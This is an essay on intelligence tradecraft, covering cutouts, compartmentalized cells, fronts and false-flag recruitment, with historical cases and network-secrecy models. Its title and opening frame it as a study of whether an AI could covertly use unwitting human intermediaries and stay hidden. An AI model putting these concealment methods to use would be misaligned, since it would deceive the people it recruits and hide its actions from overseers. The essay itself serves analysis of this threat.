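# Cutouts, compartmentalization and false-flag tasking in intelligence history, and what they imply for an AI that keeps its intermediaries unaware

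## Who knows what in a secret network

Intelligence services have long used people who did not know who they were working for, what the work was for, or both. The methods are fairly ordinary: go-betweens, false identities, sham companies, and jobs split into pieces too small to reveal their purpose. Trials, official inquiries and historians have exposed many of these arrangements, including ones that failed. These methods matter again because software can now write to strangers, instruct them and pay them. Could an AI system use people in this way, and does history suggest that the system would stay hidden?

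Shakil Afridi, a Pakistani doctor, is a fairly recent example of such a person. In early 2011 he ran a hepatitis B vaccination campaign around the town of Abbottabad. The vaccine was genuine, and local health workers took it from door to door. The CIA was behind the campaign and wanted the used needles, because DNA from the children in one walled house would show whether they were related to Osama bin Laden. Mullaney and Hassan (2015), in *He Led the CIA to bin Laden—and Unwittingly Fueled a Vaccine Backlash*, reconstructed these events from interviews and the leaked report of a Pakistani commission of inquiry. Afridi never reached the children, but he did get a telephone number at the gate. American commandos killed bin Laden in the house on 2 May, and Pakistan's main intelligence service, the ISI, arrested Afridi three weeks later.

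No one disputes that the CIA recruited Afridi. Devpolicy's *The needle and the damage done* reports that senior American officials, including Leon Panetta, then Defense Secretary, have acknowledged it. What Afridi himself knew is much less clear. He told the commission, which thought him an unreliable witness, that he had met his American contacts, "Kate" and "Sue", through the charity Save the Children, which denies any involvement. He had allegedly told the ISI earlier that the CIA recruited him. But American intelligence specialists told Mullaney and Hassan that even if he knew about the CIA, he almost certainly didn't know who lived in the house. He may therefore have known whom he was working for without knowing what the work was for.

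### The terms

The principal is the person, service or system whose goals a network serves. Here it was the CIA. An agent carries out tasks for a principal without being its staff officer. The CIA calls its own employees "officers", a distinction films have blurred, and its *Spy Speak Glossary* says an agent is typically a foreigner who spies on his or her own country for the United States. That definition is too narrow for this history, since many agents never see a secret and instead rent flats or carry parcels. An AI agent, by contrast, is an AI system that acts on its own. The handler is the officer or other person who instructs, pays and questions the agent. Sue was Afridi's handler by the time he went to the gate.

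A cutout is a go-between who passes messages, money or goods so that the two sides don't need to know each other. The Church Committee, which investigated U.S. intelligence services for the Senate in the mid-1970s, defined a cutout as someone a service uses "to conceal contact between members of a clandestine activity or organization". Ideally the cutout knows only where to collect and where to deliver.

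Compartmentalization means giving each person only the knowledge their task requires. Intelligence services do this with their own staff as well as with agents. The Church committee's glossary includes "bigot lists" ("bigot" here means "narrow"), which name the few people with access to one very sensitive class of information. A network can also be compartmentalized into cells, whose members know each other but not the rest of the network. Police who break one cell then get a handful of names and, if the arrangement holds, nothing that leads them to another cell.

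A front is a company, foundation or association that looks independent but has a hidden owner who controls it. The Church committee distinguished "notionals", which existed only on paper, from "proprietaries", which could do real business. For example, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that did a great deal of business.

In agent recruitment, a "false flag" means leading an agent to believe that he or she serves a different principal from the real one. This is narrower than the newspaper sense of an attack staged to look like somebody else's. Mark Reagan's *Terms & Definitions of Interest for Counterintelligence Professionals* (2014), a compilation for the US Defense Department, has around ten definitions of the term and its variants from manuals and reference books, and most of them give essentially the recruitment sense. A front,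 which conceals that a hidden owner exists, can help with a false flag. But an agent recruited under a false flag may know that a foreign service is paying and be wrong about which one.

### Not knowing the principal, not knowing the purpose

In intelligence work, "witting" and "unwitting" mean aware and unaware, but the terms are ambiguous because they don't specify what the person is unaware of. The CIA currently defines a false flag as "a deliberate misrepresentation of motives or identity", which combines two different lies, one that hides the purpose and one that hides the principal. The U.S. Senate committee was more careful in its entry for "interview", which describes a person who knows that he or she is giving information, but often has no awareness of "the true connection or purposes of the interviewer". There are four possible positions, because a person can know both the connection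 and the purposes, only the connection, only the purposes, or neither.

| | Knows the principal | Does not know the principal |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows the purpose** | Michael Josselson, who ran an association of anti-communist intellectuals for the CIA | Arabs who agreed to spy for the CIA and were really spying for Israel |
| **Does not know the purpose** | Shakil Afridi, if he knew that he was working for the CIA | The two women who smeared a nerve agent on Kim Jong-nam, half-brother of North Korea's leader, in 2017 and said they took it for a video prank |

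According to the memoirs of the CIA officer Duane Clarridge, which Reagan quotes, Israeli officers often impersonated CIA officers when they tried to recruit Arabs. A man recruited this way knows he is a spy, so he takes precautions and keeps quiet for his own sake. He is mistaken only about whom he is spying for. The two women in the Kim case, if their account is true, did not know there was an operation at all. People in that position behave naturally, which helps them get past guards and cameras, but they also have no reason to hide anything from a friend, a policeman or a reporter.

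Afridi's place in the table depends on whose account you believe. If he thought he was working for a charity, he belongs one cell to the right. The health workers who went door to door for him presumably belong there either way.

Agents also tend to remain ignorant of a hidden principal for longer than of a hidden purpose. The purpose often comes out when the job succeeds, because the agent can see the result, such as a death or a fire. Afridi claimed that he understood his role only after his arrest, by which time the Abbottabad raid was known worldwide. The principal can stay hidden however many jobs succeed. Most of Crypto AG's staff worked for decades without learning who owned the firm.

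### Suspecting and not asking

The four boxes leave out people who suspect without knowing, a state that may be more common than any of the four. The association Josselson ran, the Congress for Cultural Freedom, published magazines and held conferences to win the European left away from communism. The CIA founded it and paid for it partly through bogus foundations until the press exposed the arrangement in 1967. Troy (2002), reviewing Frances Stonor Saunders's *The Cultural Cold War* in the CIA's own journal, wrote that only a few of those who benefited from the agency's support were witting, although a large number suspected.

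People who had suspicions did not ask questions. Boynton (2000), reviewing the same book for *Salon*, quotes an associate of Josselson's who recalled that Josselson had tried to tell some people, but they did not want to hear. Knowing more would have obliged them to leave, "so they refused to know". Boynton wonders whether this grey zone was the key to the whole programme. That seems plausible, since the principal doesn't have to lie well to someone who avoids finding out. But such a person is not an ally. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin privately assured Melvin Lasky, who edited the Congress's magazine *Encounter*, that sensible men would understand about the money. When the story broke, Berlin attacked Lasky for compromising decent people.

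Afridi may have been in this state too. Kate made him hide in the back of her car on the way to their meetings, which a vaccination programme would not normally require. He reported no suspicions to his interrogators.

### What the principal gains

A captured agent can betray only what he or she knows. If the specialists are right about Afridi, the ISI could have arrested him in April 2011 and questioned him for a month without hearing bin Laden's name. Robert Grenier, a former head of counterterrorism at the CIA, told Mullaney and Hassan that the agency would have been very reluctant to tell Afridi about bin Laden.

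However, keeping an agent unaware protects only what the principal withheld. The agent can still reveal the faces, places, dates and sums of money he remembers. After the raid, the ISI began questioning anyone who had approached the house and soon learned of the vaccination drive. Afridi could then describe two women, a warehouse and a payment of 1.3 million rupees into his own bank account.

Keeping people unaware also lets an intelligence service use those who would otherwise refuse. An Arab who would never work for Israel may do so if he thinks he is working for Washington, and a novelist who would refuse a government salary may accept government money as a foundation grant. A 1950 US National Security Council directive, which Boynton quotes, described the most effective propaganda as the kind in which the subject moves in the desired direction "for reasons he believes to be his own".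 Unaware people are presumably cheaper too, since they charge less for a job they think is harmless.

Defenders of the Congress for Cultural Freedom argued that the CIA had simply helped people to say what they would have said anyway. If so, the deception was easy, because nobody had to act out of character. Deceiving an unwitting double agent is much harder, because he believes he is serving one side while the other uses him to damage it. Begoum's *Observations on the Double Agent*, a formerly secret CIA article from about the early 1960s, calls such a person "an extremely rare bird" because the manipulation takes skill of the highest order. Keeping up a lie through years of contact with a suspicious professional takes far more effort than deceiving a stranger for an afternoon.

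Finally, the principal can deny responsibility. The U.S. Senate committee defined covert operations as those planned to conceal the sponsor, or at least to let the sponsor plausibly deny involvement. An agent who cannot name the principal cannot testify against it. The committee also recorded that deniability had spread upwards, as high officials and their subordinates came to talk to one another in language too imprecise to reveal who had authorized what. Some people at the top of the chain were therefore ignorant too, and others pretended to be. Senator Charles Mathias, in his additional views in the same report, thought the doctrine no longer worked because secret operations had grown too large to deny plausibly. He wanted a rigorous paper trail for every approved operation, so that somebody would have to answer for it.

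### What it costs

People who never agreed to serve a principal owe it nothing when they learn that they have been serving it. In 1967 Michael Wood, a former staff member of the National Student Association, told the magazine *Ramparts* that the CIA was secretly funding the association. The CIA's declassified internal history of the affair quotes another former officer of the association: "The few who knew prostituted us all." He was as angry at the colleagues who had known as he was at the agency. In less than a week, reporters tracing the funding had exposed the CIA's sponsorship of dozens of other American organizations.

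Willing agents can be unreliable too. Begoum thought that perhaps a majority of willing double agents had much in common with con men, and were reliable roughly as far as their instructions matched their own interests. Even so, a handler has some hold over a willing agent. Begoum defined control as the ability to start, change or stop an agent's behaviour through physical or psychological leverage, and warned that it is nearly always partial. A handler lacks most of that leverage over an unwitting agent, because appealing to the cause or threatening exposure would reveal that there is something to expose.

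Agents who don't know the purpose of an operation also cannot use their judgement when plans change. At the gate in Abbottabad a woman told Afridi that nobody was home, which ended the needle plan. He insisted on speaking to the owner and got a telephone number. The number was important because the CIA already knew the name attached to it as that of bin Laden's courier. Afridi could not have known this, and he might as easily have gone on to the next house.

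He was also poorly placed to judge his own danger. The CIA had time to get him out after the raid, and his family had American visas, yet he was still in Pakistan three weeks later. He told the commission that he had meant to finish the second round of vaccinations. The ISI says it caught him fleeing to Afghanistan, which his wife denies. A tribal court later sentenced him to 33 years in prison, officially for financing a militia, because his family had paid the militia a ransom to release him.

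A principal may barely be able to direct unwitting people who are numerous and opinionated. According to The National Interest's *You Had To Be There*, the CIA seldom sent instructions to the intellectuals of the Congress for Cultural Freedom, and they almost always ignored the ones it sent. Troy estimated that *Encounter* ran about 2,000 articles and reviews in its CIA years, and found that Saunders could cite only two cases, both rather dubious, in which the agency may have blocked one. Saunders would reply that the money distorted the whole enquiry without any need for instructions. They may both be right, but such diffuse influence is of little use to a principal who needs a specific task done at a specific time.

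Checking an unwitting agent's results is harder too, because the handler's questions can reveal the purpose. A handler who asks whether there was a tall man on the top floor has more or less disclosed it. The CIA's plan for Abbottabad avoided this problem by relying on things Afridi could hand over without understanding them: needles for a laboratory and, as it turned out, a phone number for call interceptors. Most work doesn't produce results that an agent can hand over this way.

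Begoum told handlers to test double agents continuously, with polygraphs early on and later, records searches, surveillance, telephone taps and close analysis of what the agents reported. A man who thinks he works for a charity would wonder why he was being given a polygraph test or questioned for hours about his contacts. The principal therefore has to check on him without his knowledge, using watchers, taps or a second source, and each of these methods brings in more people who must know something about the operation.

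## How cells and cutouts keep agents apart

Every watcher or second source a principal brings in is another person the police might arrest. A service can't avoid that risk, but it can limit who knows whom, so that one arrest leads to few others.

In a very short chain, a source copies a document and gives it to a courier, who acts as a cutout and carries it to a handler, who sends it to headquarters. The source knows the courier's face and probably a false first name. The courier knows both the source and the handler, though perhaps only by their faces and meeting places. The handler usually knows the source's real name and job, because he has to judge the material. Headquarters has files on all three.

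The damage from an arrest therefore depends on where in the chain it happens. A source who talks can describe the courier, but a courier who talks can identify people on both sides of him, so a cutout protects the others only while he stays free or silent. A handler can give away every source he runs, which is one reason services prefer handlers with diplomatic immunity. The police can't arrest the staff at headquarters, but the other side may read headquarters' messages, which may also identify people.

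### Thirteen people and one arrest

Imagine thirteen people who all know each other. The police arrest one, he tells them everything, and he has exposed the other twelve.

Twelve of them could instead form three cells of four, with the thirteenth as a cutout who knows only the three cell leaders. An ordinary member can name the three others in his cell. A leader can name his three cellmates and the cutout, and the cutout can name the three leaders. On average, one arrest then exposes 42/13, or about 3.2, people instead of twelve.

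That counts only the first confession. If everyone talks, the whole network is still exposed, but it takes four rounds of interrogation. An ordinary member names his leader, the leader names the cutout, the cutout names the other two leaders, and they name their members. Cells protect a network mostly through this delay, which gives the people further along the chain time to flee.

### Secrecy against efficiency

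Separation also slows a network, since messages pass through more people. Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, quantify both sides of this trade-off. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) gives their formulas.

The information measure, I, is high when messages need few hand-overs. For each pair of members, count the links in the shortest chain of acquaintance between them. Then

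I = n(n − 1) / Σ ℓij

where n is the number of members, ℓij is the length of the chain from i to j, and the sum runs over every ordered pair. If everybody knows everybody, I is 1. If the network is in pieces with no contact between them, the distance between the pieces is infinite and I is 0.

The secrecy measure, S, is the share of the network that should stay hidden after the police detect one member:

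S = Σ αi ui

Here αi is the probability that i is the member the police detect, and ui is the fraction of the network that stays hidden if i is detected. In the simplest version, the police are equally likely to detect anyone, so αi = 1/n. Each of the di people whom i knows is then exposed with probability p, which gives ui = (n − 1 − p·di)/n. The best network is the one with the highest S × I.

The table applies this to thirteen people with p = 1, meaning a detected member always leads the police to all his contacts. In the star, one person knows the other twelve, who know only him.

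| Network | Others exposed by one arrest, on average | Rounds to reach everyone from an ordinary member | I | S | S × I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows everyone | 12 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Three cells and a cutout | 3.2 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Star | 1.8 | 2 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.42 |

Lindelauf and colleagues found that the star is the best of all connected networks when p is high. When p is low, the best network is one in which everyone knows everyone, because each contact then adds little risk. For thirteen people, the two networks tie at p = ½.

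According to the documentation of *secrecy_graph*, a program that computes these measures, it is fair to assume that the police are equally likely to find anyone in the initial phase of an operation, but after that central people are more likely to attract attention. Lindelauf and colleagues therefore also tried αi = (di + 1)/(2m + n), where m is the total number of links, so that people with more links are more likely to be found. The person at the centre of the thirteen-person star now has a 35% chance of being the one the police find, which would expose everyone else. The star's score drops from 0.42 to 0.30. If each of the other twelve also knows two neighbours, the star becomes a wheel and the score rises slightly, to 0.32. Reinforced rings and wheels were the best structures that Lindelauf and colleagues found for this case.

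Three cells and a cutout score about 0.25 either way, a somewhat poor result for the classic design. I think this is mostly due to the formulas.

The information measure penalizes the distance between every pair of members, including those with no reason to talk, such as a source in a ministry and a source in an aircraft factory. The secrecy measure stops after the first confession, so the four rounds don't affect it. The measures suit a group planning a joint attack better than a spy network.

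Even attackers don't seem to optimize their cells much for secrecy. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* reports that the cells behind attacks in Southeast Asia and Madrid became more densely connected as the attack approached, and did little to rearrange themselves. Rearranging would have distracted them from the attack.

The person at the centre can also hide behind others. *On the Construction of Covert Networks* (Waniek, Michalak and colleagues, 2017) presents a network design in which "captains" surround the leaders and pass on their influence. Every captain always looks more central than any leader on the three standard measures that analysts use. The captains are in effect cutouts who draw attention away from the leaders.

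### Knowing someone as a hold over them

*How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2008) presents an economic model in which criminals need to know about each other because they can't sue a partner who shirks. If Ann gives Bob her address or some incriminating evidence, Bob can hurt her, so she has a reason to do her share. But if the police catch Bob, they also catch Ann.

Baccara and Bar-Isaac's 2006 draft models this as a repeated game among N members. Each member who cooperates gives everyone a benefit λ but gives up c. Since c is more than λ but less than Nλ, the group does best if everyone cooperates, but each member is tempted not to. A member whom the police detect loses b. The police then always detect anyone who has confided in that member, directly or through a chain.

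Suppose the police have the same probability α of finding each member independently. Each time one member confides in another, the group's expected loss rises by b·α(1 − α), which is the penalty times the chance that the police find the confidant and would otherwise have missed the person who confided. The gain from one more cooperating member is Nλ − c. If the gain is larger than the loss, the best structure is a set of pairs, in which each member has a hold over the other and knows nothing about anyone else. Members should tell each other nothing if the gain is smaller, if they are so patient that they would cooperate anyway, or if they are so impatient that threats don't move them.

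Unequal risks can produce a hierarchy instead. In a four-person example, the group loses 2 for each person detected and gains 1 from each link. The police have a one in four chance of finding each of A and B, and a higher chance, β, of finding each of C and D. A and B should always pair up. C and D should also pair up if β is at most 7/16. Above that, C and D should confide in A or B, because the police are already so likely to catch them that the extra exposure matters less.

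The advice for the police is to leave one member entirely alone and divide their budget among the rest if spreading it equally can't deter the members from confiding in each other. The others will then confide in the member left alone, but nobody will have a hold over him, so he may do no work.

A network of isolated pairs can be the best possible structure in Baccara and Bar-Isaac's model, but it scores zero in Lindelauf and colleagues' model because the pairs can't reach each other. An intelligence service that pays its agents and instructs them separately needs neither communication among all of them nor mutual blackmail, so it could presumably manage with fewer links than either model allows for.

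Neither model includes a headquarters that writes things down. In both failures described below, the trail began with a message to or from Moscow.

### Harry Gold's second errand

In June 1945 Harry Gold, a Philadelphia chemist, travelled to Santa Fe to collect papers from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the atomic bomb laboratory in Los Alamos. Gold had been involved in Soviet espionage since 1934 and had already met Fuchs three times. He passed everything on to a Soviet officer he knew as "John", whose real name was Anatoli Yatskov.

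This time Yatskov wanted Gold to make a second visit, to David Greenglass, a soldier in Albuquerque who worked as a machinist at Los Alamos. Greenglass's link to Soviet intelligence ran through his brother-in-law in New York, Julius Rosenberg. According to Shmoop's *Harry Gold Timeline and Summary*, a study guide and so not the strongest source, Gold protested that the errand was against the rules before he gave in. He paid Greenglass about $500 and took his information east along with Fuchs's.

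Using Gold for both Fuchs and Greenglass saved sending a second courier across the continent. Spartacus Educational's *Harry Gold* quotes the historian Allen Weinstein on a message of August 1945, in which the Soviet station planned to repeat the lapse by having Gold meet both men again in mid-September. Fuchs and Greenglass still knew nothing of each other's spying, but Gold could now identify them both.

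The trail to him started with a cable that a Soviet intelligence officer in New York sent to Moscow in February 1944, more than a year before the trip. American codebreakers later read it in the Venona project. According to the American science programme NOVA, the FBI gave the British this and other evidence against Fuchs in 1949. MI5, the British security service, began questioning him that December, and he confessed on 24 January 1950.

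Fuchs knew his courier, Gold, only as "Raymond". The Nuclear Museum quotes the FBI agent Robert Lamphere, who recalled that the description seemed to fit about two million American men. Fuchs did not identify Gold from a photograph until 22 May. The false name gave the network almost four months, but nobody used that time to get Gold out of reach.

Gold confessed, and by 1 June he was telling the FBI about a soldier in Albuquerque. The FBI identified the soldier as Greenglass and arrested him, and Greenglass named Julius Rosenberg. That summer the FBI arrested Rosenberg and his wife Ethel, who was Greenglass's sister. The Rosenbergs named nobody, so this line of confessions ended with them. The United States executed both in 1953.

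Without the Albuquerque errand, Gold could have given the FBI only Fuchs, who was already in prison, Yatskov, who had left the country, and some older contacts. The FBI might well have found Greenglass and the Rosenbergs anyway, because Venona pointed to them too, but a decrypt was not enough for a trial. The US Energy Department's OSTI history explains that the decrypts also exposed Theodore Hall, another Los Alamos spy, but that the government lacked the other evidence it needed to prosecute him. Hall had used different couriers from Fuchs and Greenglass, and no courier had confessed to meeting him.

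### Three addresses in Berlin

"Red Orchestra" was the German security service's name for the Soviet spy networks in wartime Western Europe. The Berlin group centred on Harro Schulze-Boysen, an officer in the Air Ministry, and Arvid Harnack, a senior official in the Economics Ministry. The group had excellent sources, but its radio operators were amateurs. A Soviet officer gave them transmitters shortly before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and they could not keep up regular contact with Moscow.

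On 28 August 1941, Moscow radioed Victor Sukolov, an experienced man it had in Brussels under the code name Kent, and ordered him to visit three addresses in Berlin and find out why the link kept failing. The German journal APuZ (1955) reports that the message gave the address of the writer Adam Kuckhoff and clues to the identities of Schulze-Boysen and Harnack. The Brussels and Berlin networks had been separate, but this one enciphered message connected them, and German stations had been recording such traffic since the summer.

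The order worked in the short run. Sukolov met the two leaders in Berlin's Tiergarten park in October, repaired their radio sets and arranged for Brussels to transmit whatever Berlin could not. The group sent Moscow hundreds of reports, including the timetable for the German offensive in the Caucasus. With the German army advancing on Moscow, headquarters might reasonably have accepted the risk even if it had thought it through.

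The Germans raided the Brussels radio house in December 1941 and found about 120 enciphered texts. Sukolov escaped to France. The CIA's *The Rote Kapelle* (1979) reports that in May 1942 the Belgian survivors came under Konstantin Jeffremov, a Soviet officer who had until then worked so independently that Leopold Trepper, the chief of the other network, did not know of his activities. Jeffremov thereby acquired Trepper's forger, Abraham Rajchmann, who had been seeing a German penetration agent for about a year despite Trepper's repeated orders to stop. In July Rajchmann set up a meeting between Jeffremov and this agent, and the Germans arrested Jeffremov there.

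The arrests then followed the links between agents, much as in the thirteen-person example. Jeffremov gave up Maurice Peper, his go-between with Rajchmann. Peper gave up one man in Brussels and another in Amsterdam, so the loss of one cutout exposed people in two countries. The Germans also caught Johannes Wenzel, a radio operator who had served several of the networks, and used his transmitter for the first of several radio games.

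The accounts differ on how the Germans read the message of August 1941. APuZ says codebreakers recovered three names and addresses from it on 15 July 1942, but also credits the cipher key that Wenzel gave up. The CIA chronology says he was not arrested until 30 July. Either way, the message was still useful to the Germans after about eleven months. The Gestapo arrested Schulze-Boysen at the end of August and the Harnacks soon afterwards.

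*Supplement to notes on the Espionage Organization "Rote Kapelle"*, a post-war statement in the CIA's file on the Gestapo officer Horst Kopkow, maintains that the Germans could only have penetrated the Berlin group through Belgium. That may overstate the group's security. Schulze-Boysen stood guard in uniform, pistol in hand, while young people put up anti-Nazi posters at night, and a few hours later he would draft a message to Moscow. APuZ calls it almost a miracle that nobody caught him sooner. Because he mixed political work with espionage, his arrest also doomed several dozen people whom the Gestapo might otherwise have missed.

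Moscow contributed to the failure by sharing couriers and radio operators between compartments. Real separation requires one of each for every compartment, and Moscow didn't have enough. Each time it shared one, as Yatskov did with Gold, the sharing solved an immediate problem.

Rudolf von Scheliha, a diplomat in the German Foreign Office, had no connection with Schulze-Boysen's circle, even privately. But Berlin had too few radio operators, so in 1941 Moscow had Sukolov contact Scheliha's secretary, Ilse Stöbe. Sukolov assigned them Kurt Schulze, who also gave lessons to Schulze-Boysen's operator, and reported the contact by radio. The Germans deciphered that report too, and arrested Stöbe in September 1942. According to APuZ, Scheliha might have lasted until the end of the war without the shortage.

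Moscow did not know about the arrest. Dissatisfied with Scheliha's recent reports, it parachuted in a courier, Heinrich Koenen, with a receipt for $6,500 that Scheliha had signed in 1938. Koenen was to use the receipt to blackmail Scheliha into working harder. The Germans had learned from another intercepted radio message that Koenen was coming, and a Gestapo woman was waiting for him when he went to Stöbe's flat.

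## Recruiting agents under a false flag

Koenen went to Stöbe's flat expecting a colleague, and his mistake lasted only until the Gestapo arrested him. A false-flag recruiter has to sustain such a mistake for months or years while the agent works. He picks a principal the target would willingly serve and shows some evidence that he belongs to it. From then on he can ask only for what that principal would plausibly want.

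### Choosing the flag

The KGB needed false flags in North Africa because hardly any American official there would deal with a Soviet citizen. The Interpreter's *Notes on False Flags in US Institutions in North Africa* (2018) summarizes and quotes a secret 1988 KGB manual on the problem. The manual matched flags to targets. Palestinians who worked in American offices could be recruited in the name of one of the Palestinian organizations, each of which had its own intelligence service. Secretaries who were lonely and short of money responded best to men from banks, oil companies and trading firms. An American in an embassy's economic section might talk to a Frenchman from Alstom, a real company with American competitors.

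The flag also had to suit the recruiter. A former diplomat with nationalist friends could claim to represent a nationalist organization, and an Arab recruiter had to share the target's ethnic group or branch of Islam.

Recruiters got the best results when they claimed to act for the host country's own security service, because local employees of American offices saw working for it as "an inevitable necessity". In one case, the KGB secretly recruited "M", an officer of the local counterintelligence service. M then recruited "K", a technician at the American consulate, in the name of that service, and K helped with what was evidently a bugging operation. The Americans found the hiding places but could not establish that the Soviets were behind them. K did not give M away, for fear of what the local service might do. M did not need to forge proof of his affiliation because he really was a counterintelligence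 officer. His position also gave him a hold over K that handlers normally lack over unwitting agents.

Even so, the author complained that KGB stations in the region used false flags "very rarely". The main obstacle was a shortage of good recruiter agents. Finding one could take two or three years, and it might then be some time before he was useful. Between 1980 and 1983, KGB officers recruited more than 80% of the network's agents themselves, while recruiter agents brought in only 15%.

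Some of the recruiters let the KGB down. One journalist won the trust of a man in an American office but kept postponing the decisive conversation, and the journalist eventually admitted that he didn't dare to have it. Another recruiter, a local businessman, cultivated an American secretary on behalf of a supposed European firm and falsely reported, out of vanity, that they were having an affair. She lost interest in him when she had the chance of a profitable marriage, and the recruitment collapsed.

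The worst case was "B", who recruited several people for the KGB, including one in an Arab consulate. The KGB tested him with difficult assignments and specially prepared packages, and he passed. After six years he left the country, and two years later the KGB obtained documents showing that he had worked for the local intelligence service all along. That service presumably knew about everyone he had recruited.

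### Asking only for what the flag would want

Around 1960 the KGB wanted to recruit an adviser in the Austrian president's office, whom its 1965 training manual calls Baumgarten. He had refused Soviet money. But he was a German nationalist who disliked Hitler and hoped Austria would rejoin a democratic Germany, so the KGB decided to recruit him in West Germany's name. The Interpreter's *How a Soviet Triple Agent Recruited New Spies in the West* (2020) retells the story from the manual.

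The recruiter, "Safo", was a Soviet agent who worked as a journalist in Salzburg and had also joined the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service. He arranged to meet Baumgarten at a ski resort through an acquaintance who did not know about the plan. Safo later published some information from Baumgarten in a West German newspaper and persuaded him to accept a modest fee for it, after which working for the BND was a fairly small step for Baumgarten.

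Then the real BND told Safo to recruit Baumgarten. If Safo obeyed, the BND would have an agent whom the KGB wanted for itself, and if he refused, he would have to explain why. Safo secretly recorded their meetings, including the one at which Baumgarten agreed to serve the BND, and edited the tape so that Baumgarten seemed to refuse. He sent this version to the head of the BND as proof that he had failed.

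The false flag then limited what the KGB could ask for. Moscow wanted to know about Austria's dealings with the West, but a West German spy had no good reason to ask about them. He could plausibly ask about Austria's dealings with the Soviet bloc, which Moscow had little need to be told about. Safo spent several months staging drunken fits of remorse about serving a West Germany full of former Nazis. This weakened Baumgarten's loyalty but didn't change his mind, so the KGB played him the doctored tapes and used the evidence of his treason to force him to work for Moscow. He was still doing so when the manual appeared.

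Everyone in the manual has a false name, so nobody can check the story. The KGB wrote the manual to train its own officers, so it is unlikely to have invented the story outright, but training manuals tend to present operations favorably.

New Lines Magazine's *You Don't Have to Be Recruited to Work for Russian Intelligence*, which discusses another KGB manual, from 1977, distinguishes agents from "confidential contacts". A contact may never learn that the friendly diplomat is a KGB officer, whereas an agent is always told eventually. "Always" seems too strong, because K apparently went on believing he worked for the local service even after the Americans found the devices. But Baumgarten's case shows why the KGB might prefer to tell an agent the truth, since it could ask him for anything once he knew.

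### The Gestapo's man in London

Eric Roberts, an MI5 officer, ran the best-documented false-flag network by posing as "Jack King", the Gestapo's secret representative in wartime Britain. According to MI5's *Eric Roberts' undercover work in World War II*, the service first looked for German spies among the staff of Siemens's British subsidiary. This led it to Marita Perigoe, a violently anti-British woman of Swedish and German origin. Her husband was interned as a member of the British Union of Fascists, which she thought was not extreme enough. Milmo (2014), in *Enemy within*, says King recruited for the Gestapo from 1940, but MI5 and the historian Andrew (2014), in *Security Service file release February 2014*, date the pose to early 1942.

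MI5 gave Roberts a forged Gestapo identity card and a flat on the Edgware Road with a hidden microphone. He also handed out secret ink. According to a 1942 MI5 document, the recruits had "somewhat melodramatic ideas about Secret Service work", so the service also found them a meeting place under an antique shop.

Most of the recruits suspected at first that King was an MI5 plant, and his superiors thought he had a gift for talking people out of this suspicion. Some recruits later found what they took to be evidence that he worked for Germany. Nancy Brown, who had given him details of Brighton's air defences, told him with a grin that her information had led to an air raid in which a pregnant woman and two children died. Her report had gone to MI5, so it can't have guided any German bomber, but she had seen the raid and believed she had helped cause it.

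MI5 ordered Roberts not to encourage hostile acts, only to identify people who would help the enemy. This fit his cover as a Gestapo man preparing for an invasion, who would want a list of sympathizers. It did not satisfy Perigoe, who scolded King for his lack of ambition and began spying on her own initiative. She copied her employer's papers on military matters, sketched the security arrangements at factories she visited, and brought everything to Roberts. MI5 admitted that he found her difficult to control.

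Others brought him more serious secrets. Hans Kohout, a naturalised Briton born in Austria, worked for a firm that had secret Admiralty and Air Ministry contracts related to making aluminium foil. He passed on technical details of Window, the foil strips that hid British bombers from German radar. Hilda Leech reported on jet aircraft research that a friend had described to her.

MI5 may have caused some of this spying as well as contained it. Roberts taught recruits to use secret writing, and MI5 paid Perigoe £4 a week. But Kohout told Roberts that he would otherwise have taken the details of Window to a neutral embassy friendly to Germany, so he seems to have needed no encouragement. Perigoe is harder to judge, because the network gave her money, an audience and a reason to recruit.

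The files record fewer agents than the headlines about hundreds of Nazi spies suggested. BBC News' *MI5 spy controlled UK Nazi group, files reveal* reports six agents working directly for King at the end of the war, while Milmo counts seven in the inner circle. MI5 estimated that the number of these agents' contacts mentioned in King's reports ran "certainly to scores and probably to hundreds". Many of those contacts had probably never met him. In 1946, when officers discussed exposing the network, one thought it would humiliate "perhaps a hundred fascists".

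They decided against it. Prosecution was impossible, because defence lawyers would have told the jury that MI5 had provoked the crimes. Exposure without prosecution would have driven the fascists underground, and MI5 wanted to keep watching them through King. According to Independent Online's report on Robert Hutton's book about the case, MI5 also had a less creditable reason, which was that it did not want the Home Office to find out about the operation.

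MI5 therefore kept up the pretence after the Gestapo was gone. In January 1946, eight months after Germany surrendered, Roberts held a secret ceremony in London and presented Perigoe and Kohout with copies of a German medal to keep them interested. That year MI5 planned to halve Perigoe's salary when she returned from Switzerland. As far as anyone knows, the recruits never found out about the deception. The files became public in 2014.

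### Lovers from Denmark and a peace foundation

Markus Wolf, who ran foreign intelligence for East Germany's Stasi, sent men to West Germany to start relationships with secretaries who handled secrets. The press called the men "Romeos". The CIA's *Romeo Spies* puts the rejection rate among candidates at 99%. Some Romeos told the women they worked for a friendly Western service. One convinced Helge Berger, a secretary in the West German Foreign Ministry, that he was a South African working for British intelligence.

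In 1961 Wolf's service sent a theatre director to Paris to court an interpreter at NATO's headquarters, after three other men had failed. He told her he was a Danish military intelligence officer. Denmark belonged to NATO, so she could tell herself that the secrets were staying within the alliance. But she was a devout Catholic and began to feel guilty about both the spying and the affair. She wanted to confess and to marry him. The Stasi sent an officer disguised as a Danish-speaking priest, who heard her confession, absolved her and encouraged her to carry on.

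Marriage would have exposed an agent posing as a Dane, because West German authorities investigated anyone who wanted to marry an employee with access to secrets. The service forbade its Romeos to marry, so they had to claim they weren't the marrying type. Persuasion's *Cold War Spies and Authoritarian Lies* describes one who gave in and held a sham wedding in a Copenhagen church, with Stasi agents playing the priest and the mother-in-law.

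Gabriele Kliem, a translator at the American embassy in Bonn, believed that her fiancé, Frank Dietzel, did research for an international peace foundation. A Stasi scout had watched her for two years before Dietzel approached her. *Persuasion* says the relationship lasted seven years and yielded hundreds of classified documents. A CIA account of what is evidently the same case, which gives no names, says it began with a meeting by the Rhine in July 1977, lasted twelve years and yielded thousands of documents. A Stasi defector betrayed them in 1991. At her trial in 1996, Kliem mostly wanted to know whether Dietzel had really loved her. The court gave her a two-year suspended sentence.

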